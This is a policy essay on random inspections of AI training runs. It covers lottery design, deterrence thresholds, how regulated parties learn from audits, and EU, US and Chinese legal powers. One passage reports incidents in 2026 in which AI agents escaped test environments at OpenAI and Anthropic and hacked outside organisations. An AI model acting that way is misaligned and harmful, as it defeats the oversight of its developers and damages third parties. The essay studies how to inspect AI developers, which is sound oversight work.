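China's policy for ordinary business inspections is called "double random, one public". Authorities draw both the firms and the inspectors at random, and publish the results. Drawing the inspectors at random makes it harder for a firm to know in advance whom to bribe. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants all administrative inspections, in principle, to work this way. Some firms can still face a higher chance of selection than others, because the State Council (2019) lets provinces set the frequency of inspections according to firms' credit records.

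Legal Daily's *上半年市场监管部门双随机抽查企业约54万户* (2026) reports that market regulators inspected about 540,000 firms in this way in the first half of 2026. They put about 200,000 of them, or 37%, on an official list of businesses with irregularities. With problems that common, the threat of inspection is not deterring many of the breaches inspectors look for.

China's securities regulator also draws lots to decide which companies to inspect before they sell shares to the public. A computer makes the selection while bankers and journalists watch. Witnesses can't see whether the program selects at random, so Fan, Guo and Ke, in *Public Enforcement and IPO Reporting Quality in Weak Institutional Environments*, compared the selected companies with the rest. They found no significant differences in finances, ownership or the other characteristics they examined. This test could reveal a general bias but would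 probably miss an official sparing one friend, which a published seed and formula would also expose.

The published version, *Public Enforcement and Initial Public Offering Reporting Quality in Weak Institutional Environments*, reports that the inspections screened out companies with questionable accounts and deterred later applicants from submitting poor ones. The inspections also led to the rejection of some companies that may have deserved approval.

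In one draw, the regulator selected 20 of 407 applicants, and 16 withdrew. Several people told Yicai Global that the companies left before inspections began because few expected to win approval afterwards. If the draw was fair, most of the 407 would probably have withdrawn had they been selected. Some companies may have withdrawn despite having nothing to hide, since bankers complained that the inspections were excessively detailed.

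A developer must not be able to escape inspection by cancelling a run once it is selected. If it could do so without losing anything, a violation would be worth 20 if the run wasn't selected and nothing if it was, so no inspection rate below 100% would deter it. China proposed in April 2024 to raise the random sampling rate for share listings from 5% to 20% (Mok 2024, *China Securities Regulatory Commission, Decision on Amending the List of Random Check*), but a higher rate doesn't solve this problem if those selected can withdraw without loss. For training runs, the regulator should inspect the records of a selected run even if the developer has cancelled it.

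### What a fair draw can't prove

A fair draw doesn't show that inspectors were thorough. The regulator could test them by arranging with a few developers to plant violations. If inspectors find 80% of violations, they would find five or fewer out of ten planted ones only about 3% of the time. If they find only 40%, they would do so 83% of the time. Ten planted violations would usually be enough to reveal a decline that large, as long as inspectors couldn't tell them from real ones.

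The draw also can't select a run that a developer never registered. China's system has the same limit because, as LexisNexis notes, it draws firms from a database of inspection targets. Publishing the register, or its hash, proves that nobody changed it later, but not that it was complete. But because a developer can't add a run later without being noticed, the regulator knows that one is missing if the developer releases a model and can't match it to a registered run.

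Finally, even a perfectly random selection of inspections can't ensure that violations are penalized. The Brazilian experiment raised audit risk equally for purchasing and health services, but only purchasing improved. A regulator could publish what happened after each violation that inspectors found, so that developers can judge the risk of a penalty as well as the risk of an inspection.

### Agreements between states

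When one state inspects another, the host fears that inspectors will use a random draw as cover for spying on a site they chose, and the inspectors fear that the host will learn which sites won't be inspected. A version of the five-step draw can address both fears. The inspecting state publishes the hash of its secret seed, and the host then supplies the public value. The inspecting state can't steer the draw because it commits to the seed before it knows the host's value, and the host can't predict the draw because it doesn't know the seed. With a verifiable random function, inspectors could also prove on arrival that the draw had selected the site.

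No court can force the host to admit inspectors, however. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. A public draw would make such a refusal harder to disguise as a scheduling problem, and a treaty could count it as a violation. The other members would still have to decide how to respond.

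Their response replaces the fine. They might resume work they had agreed to stop, or restrict sales of chips. Either would hurt them too, so a violator may expect a mild reaction. If it expects to lose only 30 instead of 180 if caught, the deterrence threshold rises from 12.5% to 50%.

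## What does a developer learn from being inspected, or not?

If a developer fully trusts the audit rule, and the regulator makes a separate draw for each run, the developer learns nothing from past inspections about whether its next run will be inspected. At an inspection rate of 12.5%, that run has a 12.5% chance of inspection whether inspectors checked all of the developer's last three runs or none of its last thirty. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) make the same point about tax. In the basic economic model, taxpayers already know the audit rate and the penalties, so an audit gives them no reason to change what they declare.

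A developer can learn from past inspections only if it doubts that the regulator is inspecting at the announced rate, it does not know how good the inspections are, or the regulator links the draws. A yearly quota, for example, links the draws because an inspection of one run changes the chances for the others.

### A regulator that developers only partly trust

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator is diligent and inspects 20% of runs, and a 20% chance that it is neglectful and inspects 2%. The developer expects an inspection rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. This is above the deterrence threshold of 12.5%, so the developer complies.

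The chance that a run ends without an inspection is 80% with a diligent regulator and 98% with a neglectful one. The developer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the regulator is diligent and, by Bayes' rule, multiplies them by 0.80/0.98 after each uninspected run.

| Uninspected runs in a row | Belief that the regulator is diligent | Expected inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 77% | 15.8% |
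| 3 | 69% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 59% | 12.7% |
| 6 | 54% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 34% | 8.2% |

After six uninspected runs the developer starts to violate, although it still thinks the regulator is more likely to be diligent than not. This may well be a mistake. A diligent regulator, which inspects 20% of runs, has a 26% chance of skipping six in a row, and violating under that inspection rate is worth −12 to the developer.

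An inspection shifts the developer's beliefs much more than an uninspected run does, because a diligent regulator is ten times as likely to carry one out. If inspectors come to the first run, the developer's confidence that the regulator is diligent rises from 80% to about 98%, and the inspection rate it expects rises to 19.6%. It would then take 17 uninspected runs in a row to bring the expected rate below the threshold.

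*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) gives general formulas for these changes. Let *p* be the rate the developer expects and *v* the variance of the rates it thinks possible, which measures how far apart they are. After an uninspected run, the expected rate falls to *p* − *v*/(1 − *p*). After an inspection, it rises to *p* + *v*/*p*. In the example, *p* is 0.164 and *v* is about 0.0052, so the expected rate falls by 0.6 percentage points or rises by 3.2. If the developer is certain of the rate, *v* is zero and neither outcome changes what it expects.

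A regulator can therefore protect its reputation by improving its worst performance, even if its best performance suffers. Suppose a neglectful regulator still inspected 10% of runs and a diligent one inspected 18%. The developer would start with the same expected inspection rate of 16.4%, but that rate would fall below the threshold after 24 uninspected runs instead of six. Lukyanov proves that narrowing the gap in this way always leaves a higher expected rate after a series of uninspected runs, provided that a capable inspector keeps trying its hardest. A legislature could narrow the gap by guaranteeing money for a minimum number of inspections in bad years.

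### How long would it take to catch a false promise?

A developer could also test the announced rate statistically. Statisticians often reject a claim if the evidence would have less than a 5% chance of arising if the claim were true. If the regulator really inspects 12.5% of runs, the chance of 22 uninspected runs in a row is 5.3%, and the chance of 23 is 4.6%. The developer would need 23 in a row to reject the claim, which would take more than 11 years at two large runs a year.

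A single developer's experience is a poor guide to what the regulator is doing. The developer's beliefs will depend mostly on what it thought at the start and what it hears from others.

A public record of every run, inspected or not, would help a great deal. Developers can't reliably tell from one year's count that a regulator has halved its rate, but they can detect one that hardly inspects at all. With 40 runs a year, a regulator that inspects just 2% of them makes at most one inspection in 81% of years, while one that keeps to a rate of 12.5% does so in only 3%.

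The developer that was 80% sure of the regulator's diligence would learn even faster, because it compares only two possibilities. A year's record of eight inspections would make the developer practically certain that the regulator was diligent, while a record of one would lower its belief in diligence to about 1%. If outsiders could verify the draw, developers would not need to rely on counts.

### When the inspector tries its hardest and still fails to deter

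A regulator may not inspect a firm because it can't. Lukyanov models a firm and an inspector that deal with each other repeatedly. Some firms always comply, and the rest weigh the risk of violating the rules. Some inspectors are constrained, perhaps by a lack of staff or access to information, and audit at a low fixed rate. Others can audit more often by putting in more effort. Each side knows its own type but not the other's. An audit sometimes misses a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship ends.

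After a period without an audit, the firm thinks the inspector is more likely to be constrained, but the inspector learns nothing new about the firm. A passed audit shows the firm that the inspector can carry out audits, and it gives the inspector more reason to think the firm is honest.

After enough periods without an audit, a firm that weighs the risk concludes that the inspector is probably constrained, and breaks the rules. A capable inspector expects this and tries as hard as it can, but the firm sees only whether audits happen. Each further period without one lowers the audit rate the firm expects, even though the inspector's real capacity hasn't changed. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

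In one of the paper's numerical examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time. A capable one audits 20% of the time with little effort and 80% with full effort. The firm initially thinks the two types are equally likely, and its deterrence threshold is 22.2%. If it looked only at the current period and knew that a capable inspector would make full effort, it would expect a 41% chance of an audit. A single period without an audit would cut that to 15%, because a capable inspector would probably have audited.

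Real firms also think about the future and don't know how hard the inspector is trying. Lukyanov proves that the trap must still occur after enough periods without an audit, whichever equilibrium the two sides are in. In the example, the number of periods that guarantees the trap ranges from 61 for an impatient pair to 9,892 for a very patient one. The trap could begin much sooner, so these figures don't predict when it will occur, and the theorem doesn't show how common it is.

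A few passed audits in a row restore the developer's belief that the inspector is capable, though another long gap between audits can weaken it again. A published lottery would also help, because the developer would then have reason to doubt the inspectors' capacity only if they failed to visit a selected run.

### Why deterrence can outlast a conviction

Offences often stay low for some time after a crackdown or prosecution. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman called this residual deterrence, and he called its gradual disappearance deterrence decay. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) cite US paper mills, which polluted less after the Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby.

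They attribute the pattern to the cost of starting to inspect. A regulator may have to hire specialists or study an industry before its first inspection, but later inspections are cheap. In their model, the regulator faces a new firm in each period, gains from convictions and can't commit to a rule. Firms see convictions, but not inspections that find nothing.

A conviction shows firms that the regulator was inspecting. They think it probably still is, because restarting later would mean paying the start-up cost again. Fewer of them therefore offend. As time passes without another conviction, they increasingly suspect it has stopped. After a certain number of periods, offending returns to its usual level and stays there until the next conviction.

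In a single-period calculation using the invented example, a regulator that is already inspecting has reason to continue if at least 2.5% of runs are in breach. If restarting cost 6 on top of the usual 2, a regulator that had stopped would have reason to restart only if at least 10% of runs were in breach. As the start-up cost shrinks towards zero, the cycle disappears and past convictions no longer affect behaviour.

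A long quiet period after a conviction isn't necessarily a sign of good enforcement. A higher start-up cost makes the quiet period longer, but it also raises the usual level of offending. If the regulator and firms interact often enough, the average level of offending rises too.

After a conviction, people might overreact to the news even though the true risk of inspection is no higher. Fewer people would then offend, so convictions should fall. If the regulator really is inspecting more, convictions may become more common. Dilmé and Garrett point to a six-month police crackdown on minor offences in the Georgetown area. Arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly, so overreaction can't be the whole explanation there.

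In their model, firms that can see every inspection know when the regulator has stopped inspecting, and they offend until inspections become worthwhile again. Firms that see only convictions cannot be sure it has stopped. Publishing inspections therefore increases offending when the regulator and firms interact very often. With less frequent contact, such as a few dozen training runs a year, publishing them can increase or reduce offending.

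Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, reach a similar conclusion about a regulator that uses past detections to decide how closely to watch. Opportunities to cheat come and go, for example when someone invents a new accounting trick and the authorities later close it off. The regulator keeps watching partly to find out whether such opportunities have returned, and this deters some violations even without a commitment. But if firms see the detection history too, they can work out how closely the regulator is watching at any moment, and the benefit disappears.

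Both warnings concern regulators that decide for themselves when to inspect. A regulator that follows a lottery with a fixed rate reveals nothing about its next draw by publishing the last one. If it also makes extra inspections on suspicion, it has good reason to delay publishing their details.

### How quotas give away the next inspection

Quotas suit a regulator with a fixed budget, but they make each run's chance of inspection depend on whether an earlier run was inspected. Suppose a developer plans eight runs a year, and the regulator promises to inspect exactly one of them, chosen at random. At the start of the year, each run has a 12.5% chance of inspection. After the inspection, the developer can safely commit violations on every remaining run. On average, 3.5 runs remain, and the violations do harm of 350. If the regulator instead made a separate draw for each run at 12.5%, it would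 still carry out one inspection a year on average, and the developer would comply on all eight runs.

A quota that covers all developers reveals less, but can still undermine deterrence. Suppose the regulator will inspect exactly five of 40 runs. A developer that hears of one inspection elsewhere, and knows nothing else about the year so far, can work out that four inspections remain for the other 39 runs. That rate, 10.3%, is below the threshold. With a quota of seven, the rate would stay above the threshold until the developer had heard of three inspections.

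Some schedules reveal far more than others, even when every run has the same chance of inspection. For example, the regulator could pick one of the first eight runs at random and then inspect every eighth run after it. Each of the 40 runs would have a 12.5% chance of inspection. But a developer that saw inspectors at run 3 would know they would return for runs 11, 19, 27 and 35, and no others. If nobody inspected run 1, the developer would know that run 9 would not be inspected either.

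*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from wildlife protection. Two rangers guard four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, choosing at random among three patrol plans. On average, each area gets the protection it needs. Yet a poacher who watches just one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded that afternoon.

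Xu and colleagues prove that when a fixed number of inspectors is always fully in use, learning whether one uncertain target is protected always reduces the uncertainty about the others, so some leakage is unavoidable. They propose picking the most random schedule among those that give each target the right chance of protection. For five inspections in 40 runs, that schedule makes all 658,008 possible selections equally likely, whereas the every-eighth-run plan allows only eight selections. The most random schedule can be very hard to compute when inspectors have to travel between places, but it is easy for a simple list of runs.

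Separate draws avoid the leak altogether, at the price of a less even workload.

### What can a developer learn from a pass?

A developer that complied and passed an inspection learns that inspectors do come. It can't tell from the result how good they are at finding violations, because a compliant run passes whether the inspection is good or poor. It may still notice which records the inspectors asked for and which they ignored.

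A developer that broke the rule and passed an inspection learns more. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that inspections find a violation with probability 0.8, and a 25% chance that the probability is 0.2. It then expects a detection probability of 0.65, which puts its deterrence threshold at 15.4%, so an inspection rate of 20% deters it.

The developer then discovers that a run which passed inspection had accidentally broken the rule. A poor inspection is four times as likely as a good one to miss a violation, so the developer lowers its probability that the inspections are good from 75% to 43%. It now estimates that an inspection would detect a violation with probability of about 0.46. Its threshold rises to 21.9%, so an inspection rate of 20% no longer deters it.

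The regulator doesn't know this has happened, because its records show only a pass. If developers lost little by reporting their accidents, the regulator would at least learn of some violations it had missed, and could improve its methods.

### What taxpayers do after an audit

Evidence on how people behave after an inspection comes mostly from tax. An audit may make taxpayers expect more audits and so declare more income. But Beer and colleagues note that in some experiments people declare less afterwards. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. A developer that reasoned this way would be wrong if each inspection were drawn separately, but right under a quota of one inspection a year.

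Audits may not cause all of the fall in compliance that follows them. Kasper and Alm compared laboratory participants who had been audited with those who had not, and found no significant difference in how their behaviour changed. Compliance varied a good deal even without audits. Someone who declares all their income in one round can only declare the same or less in the next, so their compliance can fall after an audit even if the audit had no effect.

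The timing of the first audit may matter too. *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (2009) found that people audited early in a laboratory game complied more than people audited later. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues suggested psychological reasons, but the result also fits the example of the partly trusted regulator, in which inspecting the first run preserves deterrence through the next 16 uninspected runs. A new regulator could get this benefit by announcing a higher inspection rate for its first year or so.

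Norway's tax authority randomly audited one item on personal tax returns over several years, which allowed researchers to compare taxpayers who had cheated with those who had not. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (2020) describes a possible "approval effect", in which an audit makes people think the authority is less likely to detect evasion in future. Taxpayers caught cheating declared more accurately for the next six years, even though they had paid no penalty. One would expect this if getting caught convinces people that audits work.

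### Fish sellers who learned from each visit

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) is a later account of the hake experiment mentioned above, which randomly varied how inspectors visited street markets in 2015. A vendor caught selling fresh hake faced a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish. The researchers sent people posing as shoppers to find out who was still selling.

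Vendors didn't know how often inspectors would come, so they had to estimate it. In the paper's model, a vendor expects a visit on a given day with probability

(*a* + visits so far) / (*a* + *b* + days so far)

where *a* and *b* describe what the vendor believed at the start. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 7, the vendor begins by expecting a visit on 12.5% of days. A visit on the first day raises the estimate to 22.2%, and a day without one lowers it to 11.1%. But each visit also teaches the vendor something about how to avoid a fine, so more visits can eventually mean more illegal sales.

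Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Visits on a regular schedule reduced it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Vendors work in several markets a week, and they tended to sell more at markets and on days where inspectors had not appeared. This pattern is weaker evidence, because the inspectors chose which of a vendor's markets to visit.

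More frequent visits didn't seem to help. One visit a week reduced sales by 16 points and two a week by 7, though this difference could easily be chance. A likely reason is that vendors learned to hide the fish, or to put it on ice and claim they had bought it in August, before the ban. Inspectors rarely fined anyone who said this. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. No vendors used these tricks in uninspected markets far from any inspected one.

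A regulator of training runs should expect the same if its inspectors always ask for the same records or always accept the same excuse. A large developer has more technical skill than a fish vendor and can keep notes on every visit. An inspection rate that deters developers in the first year may then be too low by the third.

### Drunk drivers and police checkpoints

In 2010 and 2011, the Indian state of Rajasthan ran a campaign against drunk driving in an area where police had almost never checked drivers for alcohol. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned police stations to three groups. Some stations always set up their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others moved it at random among their three best roads. The third group ran no campaign.

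Across all stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the three months after it. Most of the improvement came from the stations that moved their checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects. The difference between the two strategies was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

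Police at fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the campaign went on, while the number caught at moving checkpoints held steady. Since accidents hardly fell around the fixed checkpoints, many drivers had probably switched to other roads.

At the end of the campaign, every station was due to hold a final check on its second-best road. Stations with moving checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than stations that had run no campaign. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, although their campaign had never checked that road. Some drivers had evidently seen police on one road and concluded that another was risky too. This suggests that news of one inspection could make other developers more careful. But the effect on drivers lasted only about 39 days around the fixed checkpoints.

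Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of how drivers learn. Drivers quickly changed their minds about how often police checked a particular road, except on the second-best one. They were much slower to do so about how long the campaign would last. At the start they thought each night had a one in five chance of being the last, and they held to this as firmly as if they had watched nearly 2,000 nights of earlier campaigns.

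The researchers used the model to simulate the best way to use 20 checkpoints in each police area.

| What drivers believe at the start | Best campaign | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|
| What they believed in Rajasthan | 100 days, 40% of checks on the main road | 67% |
| The same, but police announce the start | 105 days, 40% of checks on the main road | 72% |
| Accurate beliefs from long experience | 20 days, 90% of checks on the main road | 97% |

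In the simulation, announcing the campaign adds only five percentage points to the fall in drunk driving. Accurate beliefs that drivers have formed through long experience add 30 points with the same number of checkpoints, partly because drivers who meet the police then expect the campaign to last weeks instead of days. Developers may likewise give little weight to an announced audit rule until they have seen the regulator keep to it for several years.

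## What do present laws allow?

Developers can learn to trust an audit rule only if the law lets a regulator carry it out. For a random rule, the regulator needs the power to inspect developers it doesn't suspect, to choose them by a published lottery and, for some breaches, to arrive without notice. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States clearly allows all of this, although American workplace-safety law has done so for decades.

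### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The European Commission's simplest power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it may ask a provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the documents the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The documents cover the training process, data and compute. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach first, and the article doesn't prohibit it from choosing at random which models to ask about.

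The request sets a deadline, so the developer has notice, and a dishonest developer could use the time to rewrite its records. This would matter little if the developer had already handed over hashes of those records, but the Act doesn't require that.

The Commission can also examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information a provider supplied was insufficient to assess compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate "systemic risks", such as serious threats to public health or security across the EU. An investigation of systemic risks usually follows an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, who may send one under *Article 90* if they have "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. Article 92 mentions the alert only as a leading example, so the AI Office can probably act without one. It must still consult a board of member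 states and give the provider its reasons, and a court might not accept random selection as a sufficient reason.

Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), once the European Commission has grounds, it can access source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can be as deep as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission may even require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The developer would then know that an evaluation was happening but not what the evaluators tested, which helps to keep detection methods secret.

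Neither article mentions entering a developer's premises. The Commission therefore has no clear way to make the surprise visits that suit rules about security.

### Does the power reach a run in progress?

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this means the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover a training run until the developer releases the model.

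Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it does cover development. The European Commission says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers say the EU AI Act doesn't cover such testing because of its research exemption.

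On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

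These cases began with known incidents, so they reveal little about how the Commission would treat a developer that nobody suspects. They could still settle whether inspectors may look at a model before its release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could inspect the records of a training run only after the model's release. That would be soon enough to enforce a rule on declaring data, if the records are kept, but too late for a rule on keeping the model secure while it trains. The Commission might never be able to inspect a model that a developer used only for its own research.

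The Commission can still impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total limit of about ten years.

### American states rely on reports and outside auditors

California's SB 53 was the first US state law specifically about the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. CalMatters reports that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law gives that office no power to inspect a training run.

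New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive a summary of internal risks every three months and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The law covers any company that has begun to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it applies before release. But large developers must register only themselves, not their training runs, so the office will have no list of runs from which to choose at random.

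The office can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could perhaps use this power to make developers file hashes of their training records, which would preserve evidence for a later inspector. A power to inspect would almost certainly need a new law. The attorneys general of both states can demand records when they investigate a suspected breach, but that is different from routine inspection.

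Both laws also penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A developer that wanted rivals and the public to believe its promise of random outside inspections could therefore write them into its framework, and the state could fine it for refusing one. The promise would be weak, because a developer in New York can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

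Illinois comes closer to inspection. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Edinger (2026) writes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that independent third parties must audit frontier developers' safety practices every year. The audits take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but developers know to expect them. An auditor of safety practices may also never examine the records of a particular training run.

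In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from then on. OpenAI supported both. A software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. The laws would make it easier to find qualified inspectors, but they don't set up random inspections.

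The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Companies usually choose and pay their accountants. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues warned in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that auditors chosen by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. A state could reduce this risk by picking the auditor at random from the register.

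### Congress, Britain and China

A bipartisan US House draft bill of June 2026 would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which might include the Illinois audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group as saying the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

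Britain set up its AI Security Institute without legal powers to demand access, and the institute has relied on developers to let it test their models.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services allow more. Authorities may inspect a service, and the provider must then explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. The rules don't require suspicion, and random selection would fit the government's policy for inspections in other fields. But they exempt research and development that doesn't offer a service to the public, which leaves much the same gap as the EU's Act.

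### Inspectors who need neither suspicion nor an appointment

American workplace-safety law grants a fuller inspection power. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, anyone who warns an employer of an inspection without permission can face a fine or up to six months in prison. Inspectors may give notice in a few cases, such as when there is an immediate danger or the inspection needs special preparation, and then usually no more than 24 hours ahead.

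In the United States, an employer can refuse to let an inspector in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they show that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A published lottery is a clear example of such a plan, so a random rule could make an inspection without suspicion easier to defend by showing that officials didn't single anyone out.

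| Power | Without suspicion? | Without notice? | By published lottery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | Yes | No | Probably |
| EU evaluation of a model | Probably, on limited grounds | No | Uncertain |
| California and New York frontier laws | No power to inspect | No power to inspect | No power to inspect |
| Illinois yearly audit | Yes | No | No, audits come every year |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for public services | Not specified | Probably |
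| US workplace inspection | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Yes |

### What a capped fine can deter

A power to inspect deters violations only if developers lose enough when they are caught, and most of these laws cap the fine. In the invented example, inspectors miss a fifth of violations, so no inspection rate can deter a developer whose gain from a violation, *g*, is more than four times its loss if caught, *f*.

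That limit assumes that a developer loses its gain when inspectors catch it. A fine on its own doesn't ensure this, since the developer may keep the model and go on selling it. If it keeps the gain either way, violating is worth *g* − *qdf*, and the deterrence threshold rises to

*q*\* = *g* / (*df*)

With a detection probability of 0.8, no inspection rate then deters a violation worth more than 0.8 times the fine.

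The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while training on undeclared data would gain it €200 million.

| What happens if inspectors find the violation | Deterrence threshold | Largest gain that any inspection rate can deter |
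|---|---|---|
| Fine of €600 million, developer keeps its gain | 41.7% | €480 million |
| Fine of €600 million, developer loses its gain | 31.3% | €2.4 billion |
| Fine of €150 million, developer keeps its gain | No rate is enough | €120 million |
| Fine of €150 million, developer loses its gain | 71.4% | €600 million |
| Fine of €600 million, developer loses its gain and a further €1 billion | 13.9% | €6.4 billion |

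The third and fourth rows matter because €600 million is only the maximum fine. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so a first offence might bring a much smaller one, and developers will base their decisions on the fine they expect.

The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. If such a company would gain €10 million from a violation, the threshold is 50% when it loses the gain on detection and 83% when it keeps the gain.

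Restrictions on selling the model could deter a developer more than a larger fine, because they can take away the gain and impose a further loss, as in the last row. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The procedural regulation also lets it keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. Undeclared training data would rarely create such an urgent risk. A developer that expects the Commission to use these powers only in emergencies will give them little weight when deciding whether to break a data rule.

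The Commission can also fine a provider up to the same maximum for not giving it the access it asks for. If the maximum for this were lower, a developer with something to hide could save money by refusing the inspection.

State fines are far smaller. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature, and New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A fine of $1 million can't deter a violation worth more than $4 million, even if the developer loses the gain and inspectors check every run. On a $100 million training run, a saving of just over 4% would make a violation profitable. Fines for several violations in one run could add up to more, and bad publicity or a lawsuit might cost a company more than the fine. But the caps are so low that letting these states inspect training runs would achieve little unless they also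 raised the fines.

### The case against a lottery in law

A developer that has obeyed every rule might reasonably ask why it should bear the cost of an inspection when an identical rival does not. The usual legal principle is that authorities should treat like cases alike. A lottery does this by giving each run the same chance of inspection before the draw, and it leaves officials less room to favour a friend or punish a critic. If the regulator sets different rates for different types of run, it should publish its reasons. It should also expect a developer with many runs to complain that it is inspected more often than a developer with few.

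Proportionality is the more serious difficulty in Europe. The Commission has to match the access it demands to the purpose of the evaluation, and under Article 92 it must first try a request for information when it checks compliance. A developer could argue that deep access to its model is excessive when nobody has accused it of wrongdoing.

The Commission could meet this objection by first requesting the training records of randomly chosen models, then evaluating a model only if the answers were insufficient. This follows the order set out in Article 92. However, records may reveal less if a developer has had time to prepare them. If they exposed only 30% of violations in the invented example, the regulator would have to request records for a third of runs instead of an eighth. It could probably manage this, since requests take few resources.

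Random inspections also expose the trade secrets of innocent companies. The EU's rules require outside experts to keep information confidential and to have proper security, and the Commission must consider whether they have worked for the developer or a competitor in the past year. If a case leads to a fine, the accused developer can't see other companies' secrets in the case documents, but its outside lawyers and experts may read them under strict terms. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, and recomputing records inside the developer's own data centre would reduce it further. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the evaluations that need the deepest access, partly because the information is so sensitive, and that private firms do most other audits under public oversight.

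They also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for audits, as in nuclear safety, though they call their estimates rough. The AI Office had 72 people working on compliance and safety in July 2026, and they have other duties. Sampling would reduce the number of inspections. If all of the roughly 30 very large models that Epoch AI projected by the start of 2027 were eligible for inspection in one year, inspecting 31% to 42% of them, the thresholds in the case with the full fine, would mean nine to thirteen inspections. That seems manageable if each takes a small team a few weeks, but nobody has measured how long a real inspection would take.

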